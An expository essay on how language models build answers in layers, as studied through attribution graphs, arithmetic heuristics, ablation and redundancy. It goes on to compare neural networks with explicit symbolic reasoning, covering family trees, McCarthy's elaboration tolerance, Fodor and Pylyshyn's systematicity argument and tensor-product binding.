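The best-known example of a language model building an answer in layers is a two-step question. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, gave Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku the text "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered "Austin". The model might have memorised a direct link between the two cities, or it might have identified Texas on the way. To find out which, they built an *attribution graph*, a diagram of the features that contributed to the answer on this prompt and the influences between them.

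The method begins with a substitute for the model's ordinary units. A *cross-layer transcoder* resembles a sparse autoencoder, but instead of rewriting an activation vector it predicts what the ordinary units will add to the residual stream. Each of its features reads from one layer and can write to that layer and all later ones. The version for Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active per token. For any two active features, the graph records

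contribution = activity of the earlier feature × strength of the path to the later one

The contributions to a feature add up to its net input, as in the edge detector. To keep this sum exact, the researchers freeze the attention heads in the pattern they had on that prompt. They also add an error term wherever the transcoder's prediction is wrong, so the substitute model reproduces the original model's output on the prompt. A program then removes the features and connections with little influence on the answer. According to Ameisen and colleagues, this typically leaves a tenth of the features and loses about 20% of the explained behaviour. Finally, the researchers group related features by hand and draw a simplified diagram.

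In the Dallas diagram, features for Dallas activate features for Texas. Features for the word "capital" activate a group labelled "say a capital", which promotes the names of capitals. The Texas features and the "say a capital" group together activate "say Austin". The diagram also contains more direct paths that bypass Texas and contribute alongside the two-step path.

The graph describes the substitute, so Lindsey and colleagues tested it by intervening in Haiku itself. They had grouped the features before seeing any results. When they set the Dallas features to a negative multiple of their normal activity, the Texas features weakened, "say a capital" barely changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed "say a capital", the Texas features stayed active in the earlier steps, but the model no longer answered with capitals. They then suppressed the Texas features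 and activated the California features from the same question asked about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento".

The swap is hard to explain if the answer comes only from a memorised link between Dallas and Austin. But negative multiples and injected features push activity outside its usual range, so these tests show that the Texas features can control the answer, but not how much the ordinary answer depends on them. Gentler tests on other models give more support for an intermediate step like Texas. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) wrote 100 two-step questions about capitals, half going through a US state and half through a country. They used a language model to group the features of Gemma-2-2B and found a group for the intermediate place in 97 cases. Setting that group to zero lowered the probability of the right answer, and doubling it raised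 the probability, including on questions the model had originally got wrong.

The steps also appear without a transcoder. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) traced the Dallas question through single units of Llama 3.1 8B. Its researchers picked by hand 23 units with clear meanings from 257 influential ones, and these fell into the same six groups as in Haiku. Steering five of the groups changed the top answer, but steering the sixth, for "state", did not. The hand-picking makes the match less surprising, but the result still makes it less likely that the steps are an artifact of the transcoder.

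Whether information affects the output also depends on which token's activation vector holds it. In *MicroLens* (2026), replacing Texas with California at the word "Dallas" made Gemma-3-4B answer "Sacramento". The state was equally readable from the activation vector at another token, but the same replacement there left the answer as "Austin". The model also correctly answered only 30 of 51 questions that led from a city through its country to the capital. Most of its wrong answers gave the country, such as "Switzerland" for Zurich, or repeated the city. A two-step process that completed only the first step would also produce an answer like "Switzerland".

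### What attribution graphs leave out

The Dallas example is one of the method's successes. Lindsey and colleagues say that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even then the graphs captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The largest transcoder for Haiku had a reconstruction error of 21.7%, and the error for the 18-layer model was about 11.5%. Small errors accumulate from layer to layer, and a version of the 18-layer model that ran on transcoder features without error terms matched the original's top token on only half of a set of test prompts.

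More recent open tools have similar gaps. *CLT-Forge* (2026) reports transcoders for GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B that explain about 70–80% of the variance. Features, rather than error terms, supplied about 95% of the influence at individual steps, but only about 80% of the influence on the output could be traced back to the prompt. Published diagrams show even less. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) reports that a public diagram of the Dallas question for a Gemma model keeps 22 features, compared with 1,182 that pass a threshold for influence.

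The method also takes attention as fixed, so the graph doesn't show why the attention heads selected particular tokens. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B. The graph shows that the model answers "B" because a feature marks the text after "(B)", but not how the model identified 1945 as correct, which depended on the tokens the heads selected.

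The transcoder can also reach the same result as the model by a different route. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows this in a small logical network whose true circuit is known. There, the transcoder replaced a chain of several steps with a sum of one-step paths. The usual penalty on active features can encourage this substitution. In the Dallas graph, this bias would exaggerate the shortcuts to Austin, but it would not explain why the Texas step appears.

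A cross-layer transcoder can also hide features reinforcing each other over several layers of a transformer. When Ameisen and colleagues used a separate transcoder for each layer, they saw Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature. This started a chain in which features for the city and the country reinforced each other. The cross-layer transcoder collapsed the repeated steps, so the chain disappeared from the graph. If the underlying model has such a chain, it resembles a coalition that develops across layers.

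### Arithmetic from partial rules

When language models do arithmetic, units combine their contributions and later layers build on the work of earlier ones. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how four language models complete short problems such as "226 − 68 =". They patched components one at a time and found that a few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the last position, where ordinary units in the middle and late layers raise the score of the right answer. In Llama3-8B, about 200 units per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to compute the answers with all the other units in those layers held at their average activity.

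Most of these units follow a partial rule that the researchers call a *heuristic*. One unit is active for subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Others respond to an even first number or to a result with a certain remainder after division. The first unit leaves 31 candidates. A unit for results ending in 8 would narrow these to 158, 168 and 178, and a unit for results near 160 would then favour the first two. The number 158 could therefore get the highest total score without any of these units computing it. Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of the 3,200 most important units for each operation to at least one heuristic.

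They then switched off all the units for one type of heuristic. On problems where that heuristic applied, accuracy fell by an average of 29 points from 95%, more than it fell on other problems. It didn't fall further partly because other heuristics still supported the right answer. Some units also fail to respond on problems where their rule applies. In a second test, the researchers removed units from all the heuristics relevant to a given problem. This reduced accuracy much more than removing the same number of units from irrelevant heuristics. In Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 relevant units per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every stage of training they examined.

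The model's mistakes suggest that the total contribution of the relevant units matters more than how many there are. Problems the model got wrong had slightly more relevant units than those it got right, but these units added slightly less to the correct answer's score.

In March 2025, Ameisen and colleagues traced 36 + 59 through Claude 3.5 Haiku and found that the work was similarly split between paths. One path estimates that the sum is near 92, while another computes that it ends in 5 because the numbers end in 6 and 9. Combining the two gives 95. When the model was asked how it got the answer, its explanation was instead the standard method of carrying the one. Suppressing the feature for a first number ending in 6 disrupted the last digit but left the estimate mostly intact, and the model output 98.

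The last-digit path needs an intermediate step for a simple mathematical reason. Suppose a unit receives one contribution *f* from the first number and another, *g*, from the second, and is active when their sum exceeds a threshold. For a unit that detects a sum of 5,

[f(1) + g(4)] + [f(2) + g(3)] = [f(1) + g(3)] + [f(2) + g(4)]

Suppose a unit adds a contribution from each of two digits and is active when the total exceeds a threshold. The totals for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 have the same combined value as those for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, so a unit that is active for both of the first two sums must also be active for at least one of the others. A single step therefore cannot detect the sum in general, for much the same reason that a network without a hidden layer cannot compute "exclusive or". Haiku has features for particular combinations, such as 6 and 9, and later features that group the combinations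 with the same last digit. Ameisen and colleagues describe this as a step from a bag of heuristics to a "graph of heuristics".

The same features also work outside arithmetic problems. Lindsey and colleagues found the 6-and-9 feature active when Haiku predicted the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, which is 1995 (1959 + 36). Replacing it with a feature for 9 and 9 changed the prediction to 1998. In a replication by five organisations, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues describe how GPT-2 completes "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" using several partial rules. One of them promotes even numbers after an odd one, although this doesn't help find a later year.

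These 2025 studies support the claim that many partial results combine, but they don't establish what those partial results are. Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark found that models represent numbers partly as positions on circles and add them by combining angles. On a circle divided into ten, 6 is at 216° and 9 is at 324°. Their sum, 540°, is one full turn plus 180°, which is the position of 5. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues warn that a transcoder can split a smooth structure like this into separate features for each combination of digits. In the interventions, changing those features changed the digit, but the lookup table may partly be a product of the method.

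### Contribution, necessity and redundancy

The arithmetic results show that "jointly" needs a more exact definition. A cluster is *necessary* for an output if removing it changes the output, and *sufficient* if the output stays the same when only that cluster is working. Whether a cluster meets either test depends on which other parts of the model the researcher leaves working. For example, the 200 units per layer in Llama3-8B are sufficient for arithmetic only if the attention heads still deliver the numbers.

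Suppose an output unit switches on when it receives at least 2.

| Input to the output unit | After removing any one cluster | After removing any two |
|---|---|---|
| A and B supply 1 each | Off | Off |
| A and B supply 2 each | On | Off |
| A, B and C supply 1 each | On | Off |
| A supplies 2 and keeps B silent; without A, B supplies 2 | On | Off |

The output requires both clusters in the first row, while either one is sufficient in the second. In the third, no single cluster is necessary or sufficient, but the output depends entirely on the three of them. In the fourth, B is a *backup*. A normally produces the output alone, but removing it changes nothing because B takes over. Removing B changes nothing either, so a researcher who removes clusters one at a time would conclude that neither matters.

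Comparing the effect of removing two clusters at once with the sum of the effects of removing each alone can distinguish some of these cases. A change from on to off counts as 1. When A and B supply 1 each, the joint effect is 1 and the separate effects add up to 2, a difference of −1. When they supply 2 each, the joint effect is 1 and the separate effects are both 0, a difference of +1. A difference of 0 means that the effects add. Dividing the credit between the clusters loses this information. For example, the Shapley value, a standard formula for sharing credit, averages each contributor's effect over every order in which they could join, and it gives A and B half the credit each in both cases.

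Heuristics that contribute to an answer can look redundant if we look only at the final answer. Imagine five heuristics that each add 1 to the right answer's lead over a rival, while other activity favors the rival by 2.5. The right answer then leads by 2.5, which gives it a 92% chance if these are the only two candidates. Removing one heuristic leaves it on top but lowers its chance to 82%. Removing a second lowers it to 62%, and only removing a third changes the top answer, even though all five contributed equally. For this reason, Ameisen and colleagues consider necessity too strict a test of whether a mechanism is important when several work in parallel.

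A unit's own evidence also doesn't show its contribution to the output. In the four-unit network, the evidence for unit 2 was −0.5, which counts against A, but unit 2's connection to unit 1 made A more probable than B. Without unit 2, A consists of unit 1 alone and its energy rises from −2.5 to −1. B, still at −2, is then 2.7 times as probable as A at a temperature of 1.

Trained models contain backups as well. In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Kevin Wang and colleagues studied how GPT-2 Small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". A few attention heads copy the name "Mary" to the end. When the researchers disabled these heads, the model's preference for the right name fell by only about 5%, because other heads that had done little before began to copy it. Tom McGrath and colleagues named this behaviour the Hydra effect in 2023, after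 finding that later layers of a larger model compensated for a disabled attention layer. The effect occurred even without dropout, a training technique that randomly switches units off and so makes backups more likely to develop.

A model can compensate for a removed component without a dedicated spare. Cody Rushing and Neel Nanda reported in 2024 that part of the compensation comes from normalisation, a step that rescales the residual stream to a standard size. Removing a large contribution makes the vector smaller, so the rescaling amplifies everything that remains. They also found units that normally lower the favoured token's score, but lower it less when the contribution supporting that token is removed. In the Dallas example, Lindsey and colleagues found late features that may be related to these units. The features become active just before "Austin" and lower its score. The researchers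 suspect that such features regulate the model's confidence, but are unsure.

This opposition makes a cluster's contribution look smaller than it is. Suppose two clusters each add 2 to the score for Austin, and a third subtracts half of their total. The net score is 4 − 2 = 2. Without the first cluster it is 2 − 1 = 1, so ablation shows a loss of 1 for a cluster that supplied 2. To measure the direct contribution, a researcher can hold the opposing cluster at its original −2 during the ablation. The score then falls to 2 − 2 = 0, a loss of 2. The difference between the two measured losses is the amount of *self-repair*. In the fourth row of the table, holding B silent while removing A would likewise switch the output off, showing A's role.

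Single interventions are therefore easiest to interpret when they have an effect. *ADAG* (2026), which groups units automatically, lists the model's answers to the Dallas question under an intervention on each cluster. For most of the clusters shown, the probability of Austin stays at about 95%. Intervening on the cluster labelled "Dallas Texas" lowers it to 52.7%, with Oklahoma next at 22.1%. The clusters that had no effect on the answer may not have contributed to it, or other clusters may have compensated for the intervention. Removing clusters in combination could distinguish these possibilities, but even 60 clusters form 1,770 pairs and 34,220 triples to test.

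## What reasoning over explicit symbols is, and where it differs

An *explicit symbol* is a discrete token that a rule can recognise by its form alone, whatever it stands for. A symbol system has a stock of these tokens, rules for combining them into expressions, and operations that turn some expressions into others. When a program reasons over explicit symbols, each step is a separate operation on separate tokens, and a programmer can print the list of steps. Researchers have to experiment on a neural network to find out which clusters produced its answer.

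In *What AI Can Tell Us About Intelligence*, the philosopher Jacob Browning and the neural network researcher Yann LeCun use school arithmetic to show that the arrangement of tokens matters. (3 − 2) − 1 is 0, but 3 − (2 − 1) is 2. In On the Media's *Geoffrey Hinton on How Neural Networks Revolutionized AI*, Hinton said that the only thing you can tell about two symbols is whether they are the same or different. The token "cat" is no closer to "dog" than to "teaspoon", whereas a language model turns each word into a vector that reflects such similarities. Hinton's remark is true of a single token, but an expression also has parts and an order, and the rules of a symbol system depend on both.

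The standard definition comes from Allen Newell and Herbert Simon's Turing Award lecture, *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* (1975). It defines a *physical symbol system* as a machine that holds expressions made of physical tokens and has processes that create, modify, copy and destroy them. An expression *designates* an object if the system can use the expression to affect the object, or to behave in a way that depends on the object. Expressions can also designate processes, which the system can then carry out. A symbol can designate anything, and an expression stays the same until a process changes it.

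Newell and Simon's *physical symbol system hypothesis* is that a physical symbol system "has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". "Sufficient" here means that any large enough symbol system can be organised to be intelligent, and "necessary" means that any intelligent system will turn out on analysis to be a symbol system. They present this as an empirical claim that could be false.

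Neural networks are a hard case for the second half of the hypothesis. A network usually runs on a digital computer, which fits the definition, but the computer's symbols designate weights and activity levels, not cats or uncles. If those symbols count, a neural network can't be a counterexample, however it reaches its conclusions. The hypothesis is informative about reasoning only if the symbols have to designate the things the system is reasoning about.

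### Finding an uncle by rule

We can compare the two approaches on one task using the family-trees experiment in Hinton's *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts* (1986). The experiment used two family trees of the same shape, one English and one Italian, with twelve people in each. In the English family, Victoria and James have two children, Colin and Charlotte. Victoria's brother Arthur is married to Margaret, and James's sister Jennifer is married to Charles.

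A symbolic program could store two of these facts as

brother(Arthur, Victoria)

parent(Victoria, Colin)

The first line means that Arthur is Victoria's brother. The program also needs a rule:

uncle(x, z) if brother(x, y) and parent(y, z)

The letters are variables. The program can replace each with any name, as long as it uses the same name wherever that letter occurs. Here it looks for a "brother" fact whose second name matches the first name in a "parent" fact. Victoria fits, so the program adds uncle(Arthur, Colin). This requires no knowledge of families. If we replaced "uncle" with "R3" and "Arthur" with "P17" throughout, the program would carry out the same steps.

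The rule is incomplete, however. Hinton's data give Colin two aunts, and only Jennifer is a blood relative, so aunts and uncles by marriage must count. The program therefore needs a second rule:

uncle(x, z) if husband(x, w) and sister(w, y) and parent(y, z)

This adds Charles, the husband of James's sister. With only the first rule, the program would leave him out without any sign that something was missing.

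### Finding an uncle with a network

Hinton gave his network the same kind of problem without any rules. The input is a person and a relationship, such as Colin and "uncle", and the output should be everyone with that relationship to the person. The two family trees involve twelve relationships and contain 104 valid combinations. Colin and "uncle" count as one combination with two correct answers, because Colin has two uncles.

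Each person and each relationship has its own input unit, so at this stage any two people are equally different. The 24 people units connect to a group of six units, and the 12 relationship units connect to another six. Both groups connect to a central layer of 12 units. That layer connects to a further six units, which connect to 24 output units, one per person. The network has to encode each person as six numbers, and backpropagation determines what those numbers represent.

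Hinton trained the network on 100 of the 104 combinations, going through the set 1,500 times. By the end, its output was correct for all 100, with every right answer above 0.8 and every wrong one below 0.2. One of the six person units mainly distinguished English people from Italians. Another represented generation, with an intermediate value for the middle one, and a third represented the branch of the family. The input included none of these properties. None of the six units represented a person's sex, probably because the relationship alone determines the sex of the answer, as with "uncle", which is always male. One of the six relationship units only predicted that sex.

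Later layers can combine such features through what Hinton calls *micro-inferences*. In his example, a unit becomes active when the first person is old and the relationship requires two people of the same age, and it then favours old people as the answer. For Colin's uncle, similar partial rules would favour someone English, male and one generation up. That leaves Arthur, Charles and James, so the network also needs a combination of features that excludes James, who is Colin's father.

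The four combinations left out of training test whether the network learned more than a list. Hinton trained it twice from different random weights. One run got all four right and the other got three, counting an answer as correct if the right output was above 0.5 and all the others were below it. Simple association would have done badly, because in training each of these people had occurred only with other answers. But eight answers are a small sample, and the network had seen 96% of the possible combinations. Paccanaro and Hinton (2001), in *Learning Hierarchical Structures with Linear Relational Embedding*, reported better generalisation on family relationships than any earlier published method. Sutskever and Hinton, in *Using matrices to model symbolic relationships*, later represented people and relationships as learned matrices and multiplied them instead of applying rules. They reported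 excellent generalisation.

The two rules would identify every uncle correctly, but somebody had to know what an uncle is to write them. The network found useful categories on its own, and Hinton compares this to scientists discovering that it helps to classify substances as acids, salts and bases. He adds that the comparison is imperfect because scientists would not normally be satisfied with a theory made up of a huge number of statistical "laws", especially if it took heavy computation to work out its predictions.

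### Differences that don't divide the two

Symbolic programs and networks can both use identity and similarity, but they differ in when similarity affects the answer. Hinton's network starts from identity codes, since each person has a separate input unit. A symbolic program can measure similarity, for example by storing facts such as male(Arthur) and counting how many two people share, but similarity has no effect unless a rule refers to it. In a network with overlapping codes, similarity affects the answer automatically. On all four test questions, Hinton's network slightly activated the corresponding person in the other family, a mistake the uncle rules can't make.

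Both approaches can also handle degrees. Probabilistic programs attach probabilities to symbolic statements. Suppose Arthur is Victoria's brother with probability 0.9, Victoria is Colin's parent with probability 0.8, and the two are independent. The first rule then makes Arthur Colin's uncle with probability 0.72. Some neural networks, however, are all-or-nothing, such as those made of threshold units.

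Gradation matters more for learning. Backpropagation relies on very small changes to the weights, but a rule contains either "brother" or "sister", with nothing in between. This is one reason symbolic AI relied heavily on people to write its rules. Browning and LeCun describe this work as slow and expensive, and say it proved impossible to write rules for every pattern in an ambiguous world.

A valid rule never leads from true premises to a false conclusion. Networks in general have no such guarantee, and neither does much symbolic reasoning. For example, someone who reads a puzzle about crossing a river by boat concludes that there is no bridge because the puzzle doesn't mention one, but must withdraw that conclusion if a later sentence adds a bridge. Logicians call this *nonmonotonic* reasoning, and symbolic programs can do it too. Some networks are provably correct. Checking all four possible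 inputs shows that the three-unit network for "exclusive or" always gives the right output. The guarantee depends on whether someone has proved the procedure correct. Logicians have proved this for the usual rules of deduction, but nobody has for the general reasoning of a large language model.

Researchers can inspect the steps of a symbolic program, and they can also inspect some of a neural network's. Hinton read the meanings of several units directly from their weights, and attribution graphs recover some of the steps in language models. Symbolic derivations can also be hard to understand, since one may run to millions of lines that are each easy to check but that nobody can grasp as a whole. An important difference is that the printed derivation is the computation itself, while an account of a network's steps is a hypothesis that researchers have to test by intervening on the network.

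The contrast between serial and parallel processing is even weaker. In a passage that Normand reads aloud in his podcast episode *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, Newell and Simon describe symbol systems as limited to serial search. But a *production system*, a program made of if-then rules, can compare all its rules with the current facts at once before choosing one to apply. Networks, meanwhile, are partly serial. In Hinton's network, the units within a layer compute in parallel but the layers compute one after another, and a language model produces its text one token at a time.

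### Elaboration tolerance

Suppose Arthur and Margaret have a son, Tom. Once a programmer adds parent(Arthur, Tom) to the stored facts, the second rule implies that James is Tom's uncle, because James is married to Arthur's sister. Hinton's network has no unit for Tom, so someone would have to add an input unit and an output unit for him and retrain the network. Any change to the shared weights could alter its answers about other people.

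John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", used this difference as an objection to connectionism in *Epistemological Challenges for Connectionism* (1987), a draft reply to the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky. He discusses a network from the 1986 volumes that recognised types of room from their contents, such as a stove. His example is a butler's pantry, the room between the kitchen and the dining room. The network cannot represent "between" because its inputs each describe a single room. McCarthy said the network was not *elaboration tolerant*, because he thought that adding this concept might require an entirely different network, with nothing worth keeping from the old one.

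His example shows a limitation of that network's inputs more than of networks in general. A logical language that could only describe one room at a time would have the same problem, and the family-trees network already represents relations between two people. McCarthy thought it very likely that some process below the level of symbols could describe an object and its position, though he said only that connectionist networks could "perhaps" do it. But in *A Lot of Concepts*, he claims more broadly that a program needs "more than a set of weights" to learn many important concepts.

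In *Elaboration Tolerance*, McCarthy (2003) defines the property as the ability to accept changes to a representation of some facts "without having to start all over". He studies it with a classic puzzle in which three missionaries and three cannibals have to cross a river in a boat that holds two. If cannibals outnumber missionaries on either bank, the cannibals eat them. Saul Amarel represented each state by the numbers of missionaries, cannibals and boats on the first bank. There are only 4 × 4 × 2 = 32 combinations, so a simple program can find the solution, which takes eleven crossings.

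McCarthy then lists about 20 changes that a person can easily understand. In one, there is an oar on each bank, and the boat needs one oar to carry one person but two to carry two. Amarel's three numbers cannot represent the oars, so a programmer has to redesign the representation. In a more flexible logical language, the programmer can describe the oars by adding sentences. Both representations are symbolic, but only the second can accommodate the change without a redesign, so using symbols doesn't guarantee elaboration tolerance.

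Even the flexible language has trouble with other changes. If the program already has a sentence that there are three missionaries, adding one that there are four produces a contradiction. In another variant, one of the missionaries is Jesus, who can walk on water. One could allow for this by finding the formula for the boat's capacity and leaving Jesus out of the count, but McCarthy dismisses this as "education by brain surgery". He admits that he doesn't know how to write a version that tolerates most of the changes on his list. He says that ordinary English combined with human background knowledge does tolerate them.

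With a language model, the user can make the change in English by adding a sentence about oars to the prompt. This alters the model's activation vectors but not its weights, so the user can add the new statement without rebuilding the model, which was not possible with the room network or the family-trees network. The model may or may not then solve the new puzzle.

Ishay and Lee (2025), in *LLM+AL*, gave several language models a set of McCarthy's variants. Claude 3 Opus and Gemini Ultra 1.0 solved none of them, ChatGPT-4 solved three, and o1-preview, an early model trained to reason at length before answering, solved seven. ChatGPT-4 solved five when it could write and run Python programs. Models other than o1-preview generally failed even after people pointed out their mistakes over several rounds. These tests date from May and September 2024, so they are weak evidence about current models.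 They show that accepting a statement and working out its consequences are different abilities, and that the second improved considerably with o1-preview.

It is also easy to misjudge which river-crossing puzzles can be solved, which matters when they are used as tests. *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) tried reasoning models on a version with pairs of actors and agents, in which no actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) points out that the original study kept the boat's capacity at three even with more than five pairs. Those versions have no solution, so failing them was not evidence of weak reasoning. McCarthy had made the opposite mistake about his own puzzle. He wrote that with a boat for three, four missionaries and four cannibals could cross but five of each could not. Joohyung Lee, a co-author of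 *LLM+AL*, later showed that five could.

### Exact search, proof and hybrids

A symbolic search could have caught both mistakes. According to *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026), a puzzle with *n* pairs has 2²ⁿ⁺¹ possible arrangements of people and boat, including the unsafe ones, or 8,192 for six pairs. A program can follow every safe move from the starting position until it reaches no new arrangement. If it hasn't reached the goal by then, this proves that the puzzle is impossible, which many failed attempts to find a solution would not.

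The same puzzles show why guaranteed steps are valuable, since a single unsafe crossing makes the entire plan invalid. A system that gets each crossing right 95% of the time, independently of the others, will get all eleven crossings of the missionaries puzzle right only 57% of the time. A symbolic program checks every move against the same rule, so longer plans are no more likely to contain errors. They are harder to find, though, because the number of arrangements grows exponentially.

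Proofs can also cover more cases than anyone could list. In one of McCarthy's variants, an island in the river lets any number of missionaries and cannibals cross, and a proof by induction establishes this for every number. The uncle rules apply to a family added to the database later exactly as they apply to Colin's. A network may also generalise perfectly, but testing it on examples can only check some of the cases.

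Symbolic methods probably have their clearest advantage in proof checking. A proof checker accepts a line only if it follows from earlier lines by one of a fixed set of rules. The checker can be a fairly small program, and it works the same way whether the proof came from a mathematician, a neural network or a guess. A network can therefore propose steps for a symbolic program to verify. Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry, published in 2024, worked roughly this way. Its language model suggested extra points and lines to add to a diagram, and a symbolic engine derived what followed. It solved 25 of a set of 30 olympiad geometry problems. In 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad with proofs in ordinary language, so a formal system isn't necessary for finding difficult proofs. But people had to grade those proofs, whereas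 a program could have checked formal ones.

*LLM+AL* describes a different kind of *neurosymbolic hybrid*. A language model translates a puzzle from English into a program in a formal language for actions and their effects, adding common-sense facts such as that crossing changes where the boat is. A symbolic reasoner then searches for a plan. The model also writes test questions, such as one about an overloaded boat, which should have no solution, and revises the program if the reasoner's answers look wrong.

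Across 30 problems, which include variations on other well-known puzzles, the revisions raised the number of programs that ran without syntax errors from 7 to 26, and the number that gave the right answer from 5 to 15. The hybrid solved seven of McCarthy's variants without human help, the same number as o1-preview. The variants the hybrid failed needed an average of 3.1 manual corrections before the reasoner found correct plans.

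At least 11 of the 26 programs that ran didn't give the right answer. The reasoner's plan is guaranteed to follow from the program, but the program may not describe the puzzle correctly. If the translation leaves out a rule about the oars, a valid derivation will still produce the wrong plan.

Researchers disagree about whether a general AI system should have such a component built in. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has long argued that it should, because he considers symbol manipulation basic to thought and doubts that networks can learn it from examples. Browning and LeCun, writing in the GPT-3 era, reply that people may also have learned symbol manipulation, as a cultural skill that began with communication. They also object that backpropagation can't pass through a module that handles discrete tokens, and that forcing all reasoning through the module would create a bottleneck. The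 first objection matters less when the module is an external tool. In Ishay and Lee's hybrid, the model and the reasoner exchange text, so the model can use the reasoner without joint training.

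## Whether distributed patterns can have the structure of sentences

If a network represented "John loves Mary" with three active coalitions, one each for John, Mary and loving, the same three would be active for "Mary loves John". To distinguish the two sentences, the network needs *variable binding*, a temporary link between a role, such as the one who loves, and whatever fills it. In a symbolic expression like loves(John, Mary), the position of each name provides this link.

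In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that networks have nothing equivalent to the structure of sentences unless someone uses them to build a symbol system. They accepted that the brain may be a network of neurons, but concluded that the mind is not a connectionist network at the level psychology studies. Critics have disputed every premise.

### The argument, premise by premise

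Fodor and Pylyshyn start from the premise that thought is *systematic*, meaning that anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John. They contrast this with learning a language from a phrase book. A tourist can memorise "Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat" without knowing how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. Native speakers don't have such gaps in what they can say and understand, so if understanding a sentence involves having the thought it expresses, they don't have such gaps in what they can think either.

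Systematicity is a weaker claim than *productivity*, the ability to think indefinitely many thoughts. Connectionists had denied that people are productive, pointing out that hardly anyone can follow "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved". Fodor and Pylyshyn replied that people easily follow "this is the dog that chased the cat that ate the rat", which also has clauses inside clauses. But they based their argument on systematicity, which doesn't require treating people's abilities as unlimited.

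Some critics doubt that thought is as systematic as language. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Robert Matthews points out that rearranging the words of a sentence can produce one that is grammatical but not thinkable. Jonathan Waskan suggests that thought may owe its structure more to the world it represents than to anything like language. These objections limit the claim that thought is systematic, but people can plainly think both thoughts about John and Mary, and that ability still needs an explanation.

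Fodor and Pylyshyn's explanation is that thoughts are structured symbols. The thought that John loves Mary has symbols for John, loving and Mary as parts, and its meaning depends on those parts and their arrangement. Anyone who can think it therefore already has the parts for the thought that Mary loves John. Mental processes respond to the arrangement, so a rule for inferring "P" from "P and Q" works the same way however long P is.

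Ken Aizawa objected that many symbol systems are not systematic. Suppose a program has separate lists of names for subjects and objects, with John only on the first and Mary only on the second. It can represent "John loves Mary" but not "Mary loves John". To rule this out, Fodor and Pylyshyn must also assume that the same symbols can fill both positions. They cite evidence from Steven Pinker that children never treat noun phrases in the two positions as having different internal structures. This evidence supports the assumption for people, but the assumption doesn't follow from the use of symbols.

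The most disputed premise is that networks lack the structure of sentences. On a symbolic machine's tape, the expression "A and B" contains the expression "A". In a simple network, activity in a unit labelled "A and B" could excite a unit labelled "A", so the network would infer "A" from "A and B". But the first unit doesn't contain the second, and the network would behave identically with different labels.

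Fodor and Pylyshyn say that spreading a representation over many units doesn't give it the structure of a sentence. The units are parts of the pattern, but they may not represent anything individually. Even if one means "has a handle" and belongs to the pattern for a cup, it describes cups in general and isn't a constituent in the way that "Mary" is a constituent of "John loves Mary". *Connectionist Languages of Thought* adds the requirement that a complex symbol's meaning depend on the meanings of its parts. The word "loves" meets this requirement in "Mary loves John", but the word "neighbor" does not.

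One proposal was to have separate units for John as agent and John as the person affected. This distinguishes "John loves Mary" from "Mary loves John", but Fodor and Pylyshyn showed that it fails for "John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally". That sentence would activate units for John and Bill as agents, Mary and Sally as the people affected, and loving and hating. "John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary" would activate the same units. A unit for each complete combination of agent, verb and person affected would solve this problem, but 1,000 people and 100 verbs would require 100 million units (1,000 × 100 × 1,000) for simple sentences alone.

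Fodor and Pylyshyn accept that a network can implement a Turing machine, and so any symbol system. They argue that in this case the symbol system explains thought, while the network only explains how the brain runs that system. *Systematicity redux* argues that connectionists must therefore either leave systematicity unexplained or give up their claim to offer an alternative. To escape this dilemma, they need a kind of structure that isn't symbolic in the classical sense, or a reason to think that the symbolic description of a network is only approximate.

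### Binding with a tensor product

Suppose a network represents John as the vector (1, 1) and Mary as (1, −1), and represents a sentence by adding the vectors of the people in it. "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John" then both become (2, 0). Later layers cannot distinguish the two sentences, because they receive the same input for both.

In 1990, the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky proposed using the *tensor product*. Each role gets its own vector, say (1, 0) for the lover and (0, 1) for the loved. To bind a person to a role, the network multiplies every number in the person's vector by every number in the role's vector, which gives a small matrix. It then adds the matrices for all the bindings. If we leave out the verb, which would need a third role, and separate the rows of a matrix with a semicolon, the two sentences become:

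John loves Mary: [1 0; 1 0] + [0 1; 0 −1] = [1 1; 1 −1]

Mary loves John: [1 0; −1 0] + [0 1; 0 1] = [1 1; −1 1]

Four units can hold either matrix, and their activity now shows who loves whom. Multiplying the matrix by a role vector recovers the person in that role. For "John loves Mary", multiplying by the lover's role (1, 0) gives 1 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 1 from the first row and 1 × 1 + (−1) × 0 = 1 from the second. The result, (1, 1), is John. Multiplying by the loved person's role (0, 1) gives (1, −1), which is Mary.

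This recovery is exact because the two role vectors are at right angles. Suppose the vector for the loved role is (0.6, 0.8) instead. "John loves Mary" then becomes [1.6 0.8; 0.4 −0.8], and multiplying by (1, 0) gives (1.6, 0.4), which is John plus 0.6 times Mary. Its cosine similarity is 0.86 with John and 0.51 with Mary, so a further step that picks the closest known person would still choose John. With more people and roles, these extra terms add up, and that step can pick the wrong person.

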